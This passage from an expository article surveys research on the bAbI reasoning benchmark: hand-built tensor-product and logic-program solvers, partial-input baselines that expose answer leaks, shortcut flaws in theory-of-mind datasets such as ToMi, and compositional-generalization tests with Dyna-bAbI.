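Very short vectors make this easy to check. Let the football be (1, 0, 0), Mary (0, 1, 0) and the garden (0, 0, 1). The first grid has a single 1 in row 1, column 2, and the second has a single 1 in row 2, column 3. Their product has a single 1 in row 1, column 3, which is the cell for football and garden.

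In the released story behind this example, Mary then drops the football and walks to the kitchen. When she drops it, the program performs the multiplication and stores `f gᵀ` as a new fact. To find the football later, it multiplies every stored fact by `fᵀ`, keeps the most recent one whose result has a length of about one, and reads off what the football belongs to. If that is a person, the program looks up the person in the same way. Here it is a place, the garden, so the program gives that as the answer, and Mary's walk to the kitchen doesn't affect it.

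### One relation behind eighteen tasks

Lee and colleagues found that eighteen of the twenty tasks need only chains of this one relation, with some bookkeeping on top.

| Tasks | What belongs to what | What Lee's group supplied by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a person to a place, an object to a person | the order of events, and in task 3 the previous place as well |
| 4 | a place to a place | north is the opposite of south, and east of west |
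| 5 | an object to its owner | the previous owner |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | as in tasks 1, 2 and 5 | the form of the answer (yes or no, a number word, a list); "no longer in the office" puts a person nowhere |
| 10, 12 | as in task 1 | a way to store two places or two people together |
| 11, 13 | as in task 1 | a pronoun refers to whoever the previous statement named |
| 14 | a person to a place | the order of yesterday, morning, afternoon and evening |
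| 15, 18 | an animal to what it fears, a small thing to a larger one | a "yes" on size if a chain of facts links the two things |
| 16, 20 | a kind to its member, a motive to a person | the chain runs from the general to the particular |

The deduction, induction and motivation tasks have different names, but the program solves them all with the same multiplication that located the football. If Lily is a lion and Lily is green, it stores "lion–Lily" and "Lily–green" and multiplies them to get "lion–green". For motives, it multiplies "bored–Sumit" by "Sumit–garden" to get "bored–garden", so bored people go to the garden. Task 4 mentions compass directions, but no single example mixes north–south with east–west, so one chain is enough there too.

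Smolensky's companion report makes the same point using logic. A task 3 story about an apple requires two rules. The first is that if the apple is at John and John is at the office, the apple is at the office. The second is that whatever is true at one moment is still true at the next, unless a statement such as "John dropped the apple" cancels it. If John picks up the apple, goes to the office and then to the kitchen, applying both rules after each sentence gives the apple's whole route, which shows that it was in the office before the kitchen.

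Weston's group fixed most of the memory network's failures by adding word order and a nonlinear match. These changes affected how the network read a sentence, or how it matched a question with a fact and an answer. The inference hardly varied between the tasks.

### Two tasks that need several relations

Path finding and positional reasoning are the exceptions. In path finding the directions are themselves the answer, so a method that only records that two places are connected throws away what the question asks for. Lee's group therefore gave each direction its own matrix, `N`, `S`, `E` and `W`, chosen so that `N` undoes `S` and `E` undoes `W`. Each place is a vector. One story from the data looks like this:

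| Line | Statement | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bedroom is south of the hallway. | `b = S h` |
| 2 | The bathroom is east of the office. | `t = E o` |
| 3 | The kitchen is west of the garden. | `k = W g` |
| 4 | The garden is south of the office. | `g = S o` |
| 5 | The office is south of the bedroom. | `o = S b` |
| 6 | How do you go from the garden to the bedroom? | `b = X g`, find `X` |

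The program gives the hallway a random vector and computes the bedroom from line 1. It skips lines 2, 3 and 4 at first, because they link places it cannot yet compute, and computes the office from line 5. It can then compute the remaining places. The garden is `g = S o` and the office is `o = S b`, so `g = S S b`. Undoing both steps gives `b = N N g`, so the route is north, north. The program can also find the route by trying all sixteen combinations of two directions and keeping the one that fits best.

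Positional reasoning needs a different kind of matrix. Two steps north are not the same as one, but if a triangle is below a circle and the circle is below a square, the triangle is also just "below" the square. Applying the matrix for "below" repeatedly must therefore give the same result as applying it once. Vertical and horizontal positions must also stay separate, so Lee's group gave each of the four directions its own part of the vector.

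They suggested that most memory networks failed on these two tasks because the tasks require several relations. The earlier results fit this quite well, since more data fixed the extended memory network's failures on counting and lists, which use one relation, but not those on positional reasoning and path finding. Lee's group also pointed to the Neural Reasoner, a 2015 network that revises its representation of the question at each of several layers. It reached 97.9% on positional reasoning and 87.0% on path finding with 10,000 examples, but 66.4% and 17.3% with 1,000.

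They called this a hypothesis, and it remains one because none of these studies varied the number of relations while keeping everything else fixed. The end-to-end memory network also learned path finding with enough examples, so having several relations seems to make a task harder to learn, but not impossible.

### Errors in the answer key

The hand-built programs answered every test question correctly in eighteen tasks, 99.8% in task 5 and 99.5% in task 16. Because the programs were not trained on the answers, Lee's group could also test them on the training questions, and the results were almost identical.

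They traced the remaining errors to the data. In task 5, people hand objects back and forth, and the answer key normally follows the latest handover, but in a few stories, including two in the test set, it follows an older one. In task 16, the designers' simulation was supposed to make guesses from the evidence reliable, but the evidence can conflict. One story has two green lions, Bernhard and Lily, and a yellow one, Julius, and the question is the colour of a fourth lion, Brian. The key has "green", but the most recent evidence favours "yellow".

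These faults are too rare to matter much. Together they made Lee's programs miss about seven questions in 20,000, far fewer than even the best of the trained networks missed. They also can't explain why several trained networks missed about half the questions in basic induction, since a fixed rule missed only one in 200.

### Logic programs

Other researchers reached similar scores with answer set programming, in which a person writes facts and rules and a solver finds every consistent set of conclusions. The approaches differ mainly in how much a person has to supply.

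The system in *Addressing a Question Answering Challenge by Combining Statistical Methods* (Mitra and Baral, 2016) learns many of the rules. Statistical language tools parse the stories, a translation step turns the parses into logical facts about events, and a rule-learning algorithm searches for rules that produce the right answers to the training questions. The system averaged 99.68%, scoring 100% on every task except basic induction, where it scored 93.6%. But its users still had to write some background knowledge for each task and specify what form the rules could take.

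Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, went the other way and wrote all the rules themselves. They used GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, only as a translator. Given a few examples, it turns "Max journeyed to the bathroom" into `go(Max, bathroom)`, and the solver does the rest. Some of the rules are very short. Size reasoning needs little more than this one:

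`smaller(A, C) :- smaller(A, B), smaller(B, C).`

If A is smaller than B and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C, which is again a chain of one relation.

For positional reasoning, their rules place the objects on a grid. Suppose a triangle is above a pink rectangle, a blue square is to the left of the triangle, and the question is whether the rectangle is to the right of the square. The program puts the square at (0, 0), so the triangle is at (1, 0) and the rectangle is at (1, −1). The rectangle's first coordinate is positive, so the answer is yes. The two coordinates serve the same purpose as Lee's separate vector parts. For path finding, the solver searches for the shortest sequence of moves that reaches the goal.

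The combination averaged 99.99%, against about 80% for the same GPT-3 model answering alone from a few examples. Only two of its answers disagreed with the answer key, both in task 5, and Yang and colleagues judged both questions ambiguous. Lee's programs had also missed two test questions in task 5, very probably the same ones.

Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, tried to remove the handwritten rules. In their system, LLM2LAS, the language model Llama 3.3 translates the sentences and proposes which relations a rule may mention. For tasks about events, the system starts with two general rules: a state holds once something has started it, and it continues to hold until something ends it. The solver tries to answer the training questions, and whenever it gets one wrong, a rule learner looks for the shortest set of rules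 that accounts for the examples.

LLM2LAS learned fifteen tasks without help, taking an average of 40 seconds each, and answered all their test questions correctly. Counting worked once Borroto's group gave the system a rule for counting what a person carries. For positional reasoning, they had to exclude recursive rules, which refer to themselves, to keep the search manageable. The rules it then learned were less general but covered most cases, scoring 97.8%.

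The learner could not learn tasks 2, 3 or 5. Task 5 has facts with three participants, and combining these with time produced too many candidate rules to list in a reasonable time. Tasks 2 and 3 required it to discover several unstated ideas together, for example that a person who has moved to a room is in it, and that receiving something means having it. It did learn path finding unaided, which the memory networks failed, but not task 2 (two supporting facts), which the original memory network answered perfectly with the facts marked. The difficulty of a bAbI task therefore depends on what the solver is given to start with.

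### A network that learns to store triples

Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, put the tensor product representation inside a trainable network, TPR-RNN. Lee's group had decided by hand what counted as a filler and a role. TPR-RNN learns this from questions and answers alone. Small networks extract from each sentence a triple of source, relation and target, such as Mary, is-at, kitchen. The memory `F` is a cube of numbers, and the basic step for storing a triple is:

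`F ← F + e₁ ⊗ r ⊗ (e₂ − w)`

`e₁` is Mary, `r` is "is at" and `e₂` is the kitchen. As before, `⊗` multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another, now across three vectors. The vector `w` is what the memory currently holds for Mary and "is at", such as the garden, so subtracting it erases her old location. The network can also store `w` under another relation (a "move") and store the new fact in reverse (a "backlink"), so that "John is left of Mary" is stored along with "Mary is right of John". To answer a question, the network follows up to three links through the memory.

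With 10,000 examples and a separate network for each task, TPR-RNN's best runs averaged 0.17% error and passed all twenty tasks. The mean error over five runs was 1.12%. Nearly all the variation between runs came from path finding, where a run either learned the task perfectly or got stuck. A single network trained on all tasks averaged 1.34% error over ten runs.

Schlag and Schmidhuber also removed parts of the memory. With only the basic storing step, the network solved twelve tasks. Adding backlinks left only task 3 unsolved and let the network solve both positional reasoning and path finding. This supports Lee's view that these two tasks depend on reversing relations, but only partly, because backlinks also let the network solve several tasks with only one relation.

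To test whether the network had learned rules that apply to anybody, they added the names Alex, Glenn, Jordan, Mike and Logan to eight tasks that share the same four characters. Alex appeared in training stories from all eight tasks, Glenn from six, Jordan from four, Mike from two and Logan from only one. The test covered all forty combinations of name and task. TPR-RNN stayed accurate on combinations missing from its training, and did better than an earlier leading model. Because every name occurred somewhere in training, the test measured how the network handled new combinations, not entirely new names.

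In a published review of *Learning to Reason with Third Order Tensor Products* (2018), a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS wrote that the paper's bAbI results "only serve as a unit-test". A simple grammar generates the sentences, and each has a strict three-part structure, so the reviewer was not surprised that a model built to extract three parts could solve the tasks, and doubted that it would work on natural sentences. The other two reviewers were more favourable, though one also wondered about harder language tasks.

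The objection seems right about the design. The network had to learn which words fill which part, but its builders had already given it the form of the solution. It also did poorly on longer inferences, even in artificial text. In a comparison reported by Yang's group, its accuracy on StepGame, a later spatial benchmark, fell from 70.3% with one reasoning step to 12.7% with ten.

### Does it matter that people can solve the tasks by hand?

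Weston and colleagues anticipated hand-written solutions in 2015, arguing that they miss the point because the tasks test learning. They added that such solutions were not straightforward to build, as the failures of their own pipeline with hand-designed features had shown.

The second part of this reply turned out to be wrong, since Lee's programs and Yang's rules solved everything except a handful of questions with doubtful answers. The first part is correct but limited. A task that can be solved in three lines of code can still be hard to learn. LLM2LAS, for example, was given sentences already translated into logic and still could not find the rules for tracking a football.

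But the reply does not answer Lee and colleagues, who warned that "it could be dangerous to evaluate the capacity of network models" on bAbI scores alone, because most of the tasks rest on the same kind of inference. Their warning is about what the test measures, so it applies equally to a model that learned everything from examples. A network that passes eighteen tasks may have learned one way of chaining facts and several ways of phrasing them, rather than eighteen separate reasoning skills. The reply also does not answer the reviewer's objection to TPR-RNN, since that model did learn, and the question was how much its design had given away.

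Lee et al. addressed this by building harder data that mixes several relations. Their analysis shows that chaining facts is sufficient to solve the tasks, but not whether trained networks do it. A network might reach "garden" by multiplying something like `f mᵀ` and `m gᵀ`, or by learning that some places are more likely answers than others.

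## Experiments that hide the question or the story

Researchers can test what a trained network relies on by hiding part of its input. Answering a bAbI question should require both the question and the story. If a model trained with only one of them still does well, a high score on the task doesn't show that a model combined the two.

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested models on bAbI and four other reading comprehension datasets with either the question or the passage hidden. Researchers had already found that models could sometimes answer questions about pictures from only part of the input. Kaushik and Lipton complained that papers on reading comprehension often didn't report how well a model could do with partial input.

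### Scrambling half of the input

For bAbI they used a key-value memory network, a variant of the end-to-end memory network, with three lookups and each statement stored as a bag of words. They trained one network on the normal data. For the question-only baseline, they kept each question and its correct answer but substituted a random story. For the story-only baseline, they kept each story and its correct answer but substituted a random question. Since they scrambled the input instead of deleting it, they could use the same network design throughout.

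The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Question and story | Question only | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 4. Two-argument relations | 100 | 22 | 59 |
| 5. Three-argument relations | 99 | 34 | 31 |
| 6. Yes/no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 7. Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
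| 8. Lists/sets | 97 | 34 | 79 |
| 9. Simple negation | 99 | 64 | 63 |
| 10. Indefinite knowledge | 98 | 44 | 47 |
| 11. Basic coreference | 94 | 17 | 71 |
| 12. Conjunction | 100 | 15 | 74 |
| 13. Compound coreference | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 14. Time reasoning | 96 | 18 | 50 |
| 15. Basic deduction | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 16. Basic induction | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 17. Positional reasoning | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 18. Size reasoning | 93 | 91 | 53 |
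| 19. Path finding | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| 20. Agent's motivations | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Kaushik and Lipton's main result was that story-only models got more than half the questions right on 14 of the 20 tasks, though that count includes task 14, where the score was exactly 50%. The most striking scores were 86% on two supporting facts and 100% on motives. On size reasoning, the network given only the question scored 91%, two points lower than the network given both the question and the story.

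### How the answers leak

Task 20 is the clearest case. It asks where somebody will go, or why they did something. In the sample story that Lee and colleagues print, every question comes straight after the statement it is about. "Sumit is bored" precedes the question of where Sumit will go, and Yann picks up an apple just before the question of why he got it. All six questions in that story follow this pattern, and so do nine more in three stories from the copy of the data on Hugging Face. The motives never vary either, so the last statement settles the answer:

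| Last statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| Somebody is bored / hungry / tired | garden / kitchen / bedroom |
| Somebody goes to the garden or gets the football | bored |
| Somebody goes to the kitchen or gets the apple | hungry |
| Somebody goes to the bedroom or gets the pajamas | tired |

A model that has learned these nine pairs doesn't need the question. Fifteen questions are a small sample, but a perfect story-only score suggests that the pattern holds across the whole test set.

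The question alone is often enough to infer the answer, too. One question on Hugging Face asks why Jason went to the kitchen, and the answer is hunger, as it is for Yann in Lee's sample. Four of the six questions in that sample are "why" questions like this. A question-only model can answer those but has to guess where people will go, which roughly fits its 70% score.

In size reasoning, the question alone is usually enough to get the answer. Lee's sample story asks whether the chocolate fits in the box (yes), whether the box is bigger than the chocolate (yes) and whether the box fits in the chocolate (no). Anybody can answer these without the story. The network had no common sense, but it was trained on questions with correct answers, and it could reach 91% accuracy only if the same objects tend to keep the same relative sizes from story to story.

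The 86% on two supporting facts needs a different explanation. In Lee's sample story for that task, Mary drops the football in the garden, the football is the only object, and all three questions ask where it is. A model therefore doesn't need to see the question, but it still has to work out that Mary has the football and that she is in the garden. The simpler rule of naming the last place mentioned gets the first two questions right but fails on the third, which comes after Mary has walked on to the kitchen. So the score shows that a model can do without the question on this task, but not whether it combined two facts or used something like the simpler rule.

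The counting and lists tasks have the same weakness, since every question in Lee's samples is about Mary, who does nearly all the picking up. In the sample for task 13, each question is about the pair of people who moved last, so the last place mentioned is always the correct answer.

### Where nothing leaks

On the simpler location tasks, networks that saw only the question scored about as well as blind guessing. The first task has six places, so a guess is right one time in six, or 16.7%. The networks scored 15% to 18% on tasks 1, 2, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and with 1,000 test questions, luck alone can move a score by about two points either way. Task 3 asks where an object was before a named place, which leaves five places to guess from, or 20%, and the network scored 22%. The names in the questions therefore don't predict the places.

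The story-only score of 53% on task 1 is not as bad as it looks. The sample story in *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* has five questions. Suppose a reader follows everyone's movements perfectly but doesn't know whom the question is about, and that the program asks about each person equally often.

| Question | Mary | John | Daniel | Sandra | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bathroom | hallway | not yet mentioned | not yet mentioned | 1 in 2 |
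| 2 | bathroom | hallway | hallway | garden | 2 in 4 |
| 3 | bathroom | office | hallway | bathroom | 2 in 4 |
| 4 | hallway | office | office | bathroom | 2 in 4 |
| 5 | hallway | bedroom | office | bathroom | 1 in 4 |

This reader would average 45% without using any shortcut. The 53% is not far above that, so it is weak evidence of a flaw in the task.

The 50% line means little on yes/no tasks either, because random guessing would score about 50%. Two of the fourteen tasks, negation and size reasoning, have yes/no answers, and their story-only scores were 63% and 53%. On negation, the LSTM in the designers' own comparison had scored 64%, as did the question-only network here. Both had probably learned little more than which answer is more common.

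### Which tasks hold up

Kaushik and Lipton also reported that story-only networks matched the full network on tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20. For tasks 3 and 16, this is more a sign of a weak full network than of flawed tasks, because it scored only 39% and 48% while other models had solved both. On task 3 the network scored 21 points higher with random questions. Training with the right questions must have gone wrong somewhere, since the network could have ignored them and done equally well. The result on task 16, basic induction, may explain why several memory networks got stuck at around 50% on it, since the story-only network scored 47% without knowing which animal the question was about.

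It is fairer to compare the baselines with a perfect score, since the tasks are known to be solvable, and with the designers' pass mark of 95%. Task 20 is the only one that a baseline passes with the question or the story hidden, though one comes within a point of passing task 13 and within four points of passing size reasoning. Tasks 2, 7 and 8 are badly weakened as tests, and tasks 11 and 12 somewhat weakened. On the other twelve tasks, including path finding and positional reasoning, neither baseline scored above 64%, so a model that passes them must be using both the question and the story.

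This is a favourable reading, because a baseline can reveal only the clues its network can learn to use. A network that scores 30% on path finding when given both the story and the question might easily fail to learn a clue that a better network would learn. The true leaks are at least as large as the table indicates.

Kaushik and Lipton's other results show that using real text does not guarantee that a model needs both the question and the story. On the Children's Book Test, the same kind of network predicted missing verbs better from the question alone (55.7%) than from the question and story together (52.5%). Hiding either part hurt performance much more on SQuAD, a set of questions that crowd workers wrote about given paragraphs. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, the model scored 79.1 with both the question and the passage, 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with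 only the passage.

They recommended that anyone who publishes a reading test or a new model should report both baselines. Otherwise a new model may seem better at matching questions with stories when it is only better at guessing from stories. They also suspected that datasets written by programs are especially prone to such flaws, because a dataset can go into use without anyone having spent much time reading it. Later papers have questioned bAbI for similar reasons, including the one that introduced Dyna-bAbI, a newer generator for the same simulated world.

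### What a partial-input score can prove

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model scores poorly with half the input hidden. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, sentences about somebody smiling at a camera were often paired with a second sentence about somebody crying, and the label was "contradiction". A model that saw only the second sentence got certain test pairs wrong, but it got them right when it was also given the word "camera" from the first. The model still wasn't comparing the sentences. Its shortcut depended on words from both, so a test that hid either sentence would miss it.

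A high score with half the input hidden doesn't show that a model given the full input ignores that half. A network without the story has to use whatever clues remain, but a network with the story may not need them. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took pairs that a partial-input model got right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on full inputs could still use the context, despite a strong clue favoring the original label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks but found that full-input models may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

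So the 91% on bAbI's size reasoning task shows that the task can be answered without the story, but it doesn't show what any particular memory network did. The equivalent of Srikanth and Rudinger's edit would be a story in which the chocolate is bigger than the box.

### Tests of false belief

Later benchmarks for logical rules also contained shortcuts, but the case closest to bAbI concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to understand that other people have their own beliefs, which may be wrong. Psychologists test it in children with the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

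Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) turned this into bAbI-style tasks in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, extending earlier work by Grant and others. Their program generates three kinds of story, in which Sally sees the milk being moved, misses the move, or misses it but then comes back and notices the new place without Anne knowing. Each story can come with four questions: where the milk was at the beginning, where it really is, where Sally will look for it, and where Anne thinks Sally will look. The questions about the beginning and reality are controls, as in the experiments with children.

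Nematzadeh's group tested four models that did well on bAbI, and counted a model as successful only if it scored above 95%. All four scored 100% when each story contained one such episode. When stories contained several, the scores fell to between 82.4% and 94.3%, and adding irrelevant sentences at test time lowered them to between 76.8% and 88.6%. The group concluded that none of the models could keep track of inconsistent states of the world.

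But the answer to every question is one of two places, the first or the second location of the object. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, found that four rules pick the right one every time:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | the first place given for the milk |
| Where is the milk really? | the last place given |
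| Where will Sally look? | its place before the *last* exit, or the last place given if nobody left |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | its place before the *first* exit, or the last place given if nobody left |

In the hardest kind of story, the milk is in the fridge when Sally leaves. Anne moves it to the pantry and leaves, and Sally comes back and sees it there because the containers are transparent. The milk was in the pantry before the last exit, and that is where Sally will look. It was in the fridge before the first exit, and that is where Anne thinks Sally will look. The rules get both answers right without using any information about who left. Le's group applied the same logic as Kaushik and Lipton, but hid the characters instead of the question. They argued that a test of reasoning about other people should be impossible to pass without information about those people.

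When they retrained the models, they got better scores than Nematzadeh's group had, and they traced most of the remaining errors to the question about where the milk was at the beginning. Longer stories could exceed the models' memory, so the first mention of the milk was lost. The memory network's failure had more to do with story length than with beliefs, since it scored 98.6% on where Sally will look but 71.9% on where the milk started.

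### ToMi and its own faults

Le and colleagues then built a replacement, ToMi. One randomized generator produces all the stories. Previously, each kind of story had its own template, and a story in which no character left was always a true-belief story. The generator adds irrelevant characters and remarks, shuffles the order of events, and varies whose belief the question is about. Each story comes with six questions, and their measure, joint accuracy, is the share of stories for which all six answers are right.

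| System | Earlier tasks, several episodes | ToMi, all questions | ToMi, joint | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, false belief about a belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 100.0 | 77.5 | 36.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Memory network | 90.7 | 77.2 | 44.3 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Relation network | 94.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| Recurrent entity network | 94.9 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 55.0 | 36.6 |

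The average scores obscure most of the problem. Guessing at random between the object's two locations would get half the false-belief questions right. The memory network and the relation network (which compares every pair of sentences) got only about one in eight right, so they had very probably learned to give the object's real location regardless of the question.

ToMi had faults too. Arodi and Cheung found wrong answers in its answer key while examining their own model's mistakes (*Textual Time Travel*, 2021). In one story, Liam leaves the bedroom, and Hunter then moves a pineapple from the green cupboard to the blue pantry. The question is where Liam thinks Hunter will search, and the key gives the blue pantry, though Liam doesn't know about the move. The generator failed to update its record of beliefs when a character left before the move or entered a different room. After Arodi and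 Cheung corrected the data, the entity network scored 89% on false beliefs about beliefs, compared with 36.6% in the original experiment. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but contradictory training answers could account for much of that gap.

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, found that ToMi's stories often don't say which room a container is in. They showed 20 people a story in which Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object out of a basket. When the object was a hat and Oliver moved it to a box, 80% agreed with the answer key that Ethan still believes it is in the basket. When it was an apple and he moved it to a pantry, 20% agreed, presumably because pantries are usually in kitchens, where Ethan would see the move. Sclar's group also trained a version of GPT-3 on ToMi until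 it scored 98.5%. On three sets of rearranged stories, with no new kinds of action, it scored 51%, 68% and 32%. ToMi's random distractors had not stopped the model from learning the structure of its stories.

Researchers can also check a benchmark with small trained models, as Soubki and Rambow (2025) recommend in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*. They reviewed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models and found that fewer than half looked for patterns that only a machine would exploit. None of the studies that did look found models doing better than people. Soubki and Rambow then trained three models, tiny by current standards, on four of the benchmarks. These models averaged 96.6% to 100% on the parts of SimpleToM, where large models had done very well, but only 49% to 66% on FANToM, where large models had done badly.

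In the most recent audit, *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how many separate events each ToMi question depends on. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is about two people's beliefs, but if both women watched the last move together, that one event settles the answer. Of 1,998 ToMi questions about beliefs about beliefs, only 36.2% depend on two events. Their program's answers also differed from ToMi's key on about 460 of these questions, which they link to the errors Arodi and Cheung had found.

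You's group wrote a new test in which each added layer of belief depends on a separate event. Four current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief, 44.6% on questions with two layers of belief and 20.0% on questions with four. With extended thinking, the four-layer average rose to 60.5%. People who could not reread the stories got a third of the questions right overall.

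## Tests with new combinations, new wording and natural text

Hiding the question or the story shows whether a model needs both, but a model that uses both may still have learned something much narrower than the skill a task is named after. The bAbI test sets can't reveal this, because the same generator produced the training and test questions. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. A score on an IID test estimates how often the model would be right on more stories of exactly the same kind, but is a poor guide to its accuracy on any other kind.

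Task 11 tests pronouns, but its people only move between rooms, as in "Daniel was in the kitchen. Then he went to the studio." A network that learned that "he" is whoever the previous sentence named, whatever he does next, would get a perfect score on the task. So would a network that learned only that "then he went to" changes the location of the last person mentioned, but it couldn't follow a story in which "he" puts down a football, while the first network could.

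### New combinations of familiar elements

Schlag and Schmidhuber had already tested TPR-RNN on new combinations of names and tasks. Park, Choi and Lee (2024), in *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, built a similar test called sys-bAbI, in which each task's test stories contain words missing from that task's training stories. They found that networks in the TPR-RNN family generalized better when given an attention step that sorts the parts of a sentence into roles and fillers. *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning* (2024) reuses their test.

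Those experiments change the words in a story, whereas *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) changes what the stories and questions combine. Weston's group had described a simulation with adjustable difficulty, but Tamari's group found that the published code generates each task from its own fixed script, which leaves little to adjust. Tamari's group rewrote the simulator so that a configuration file sets the events, the types of sentence and question, the story length, and filters that select rare or hard questions.

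They describe each task by its set of concepts, meaning the events, language features and question types that can occur in it. If `C₁` to `Cₘ` are the concept sets of the training tasks, the test set has

`C_test = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₘ`, with `C_test ≠ Cᵢ` for every `i`

So a model meets every concept during training, but no single training task contains all of them. Solving such a test takes compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of elements seen only separately in training. The original tasks leave plenty of combinations unused:

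| Element | Where the original tasks use it | A new combination |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and joint subjects | stories about moving | "he" picks up or drops something |
| Giving | questions about who gave what to whom, and counting | where the receiver is |
| Yes/no questions | stories about moving | stories in which objects change hands |
| "Where was the apple before the kitchen?" | stories without giving | stories with giving |

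Tamari and colleagues used tasks 1 to 13 except task 4, along with smaller sets of two and seven tasks. They trained models on the original data and tested them on the original test questions and on new mixtures. The table gives accuracy in percent. The entity network and STM are the memory models that had done so well on bAbI. BiDAF is a general question-answering network, and RoBERTa and T5 were pretrained on large amounts of general text before training on bAbI.

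| Tasks | Test questions | Entity network | STM | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | original | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Two | new combinations | 72.0 | 67.6 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Seven | original | 96.8 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Seven | new combinations | 22.2 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 57.7 | 49.6 |
| Twelve | original | 96.2 | 99.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.5 |
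| Twelve | new combinations | 32.0 | 35.7 | not tested | not tested | 67.4 |

On the seven-task mixture every model lost at least 40 points. The two networks designed with bAbI in mind came last, behind BiDAF, which has no special mechanism for tracking people and objects. This is especially awkward for the entity network, since its inventors had shown it tracking everyone's location. Pretraining helped far more than a specialized design, but the best of the 21 general-purpose models Tamari's group tried, a large pretrained model called ALBERT, still got only 80% on the mixture.

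Not all of the drop reflects a failure to combine skills. The test questions are also harder, with an average of 2.5 supporting facts against 1.7 in the original seven tasks. In addition, the original data leave out information that some questions require. To locate the person who has just received the milk, a reader may have to infer that giver and receiver are in the same room. Only task 5 of the seven involves giving, and its questions never ask where anybody is, so a network trained from scratch on these tasks has no way to learn this. T5 got 5% of such questions right when they had two supporting facts.

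But these gaps don't explain all of T5's errors. Of the 3,000 questions in the mixture, 567 depend on an act of giving, and the published breakdown implies that T5 answered only about 58% of the other 2,433 correctly. When Tamari and colleagues gave T5 about 500 additional examples of each question type from the new mixtures, its accuracy rose above 90%. T5 could therefore learn these skills, but it had not learned them from the original training data.

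### One question with four supporting facts

A story from the twelve-task mixture has twenty statements, and the question is whether John is in the bedroom. Four statements matter:

| Line | Statement | What a careful reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | John is either in the bedroom or the kitchen. | two possible rooms for John |
| 18 | John dropped the football. | the football is wherever John is |
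| 19 | Daniel is either in the school or the bedroom. | two possible rooms for Daniel |
| 20 | Daniel took the football. | Daniel is where the football is, so he is with John |

The bedroom is the only room on both lists, so the answer is yes. The reader also has to check that John never moves after line 3. In the other sixteen lines, Bill, Julie, Fred and Jeff walk about and pass the milk around.

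T5 always answers "maybe" to questions like this one, even after training on a more varied set of stories. Task 10 is the only original task that uses "either … or", and "maybe" is usually the right answer there when the story gives a person's location in that form. Tamari's group think T5 learned this association, which would be a shortcut that works on the original test but fails nearly every time here.

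### More questions or more varied stories

Tamari and colleagues tried two ways of improving the training data while still holding some combinations back. One kept the original stories and added every possible question about where people and objects are. The other generated new stories and, because the simulator mostly produces trivial questions, discarded enough easy ones that questions with one, two and more supporting facts were about equally common. Pronouns still occurred only with movement. The table shows T5's accuracy in percent.

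| Tasks | Training data | Training questions | Original test | New combinations | New combinations, three or more facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | original | 63,000 | 99.8 | 49.6 | not reported |
| Seven | added questions | 190,158 | 99.1 | 71.6 | 64.2 |
| Seven | varied stories | 17,000 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Twelve | original | 108,000 | 99.5 | 67.4 | not reported |
| Twelve | added questions | 368,831 | 99.4 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
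| Twelve | varied stories | 24,772 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 |

The varied stories worked much better than the data with added questions, despite having fewer than a tenth as many questions. Tamari's group call the gain from adding questions marginal, which is fair for the twelve tasks but not for the seven, where it was 22 points. Scores on the original test are slightly lower mostly because its stories are longer. The original stories with three supporting facts average 52 sentences, and the varied ones have 20.

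With varied stories, T5 nearly solved the seven-task mixture, so the low scores in the first experiment reflect bAbI's training data as much as the model. The twelve-task mixture was harder. T5 did well on counting and listing, perhaps because the text always states when objects are picked up or dropped, but much worse on yes/no questions.

### The same question asked in two ways

To examine the yes/no failures, Tamari and colleagues took the 446 yes/no questions in the twelve-task mixture whose correct answer is "yes" and rewrote them as "where" questions. "Is John in the park?" became "Where is John?", with "park" as the answer. Anyone who can answer the "where" question can also answer the original.

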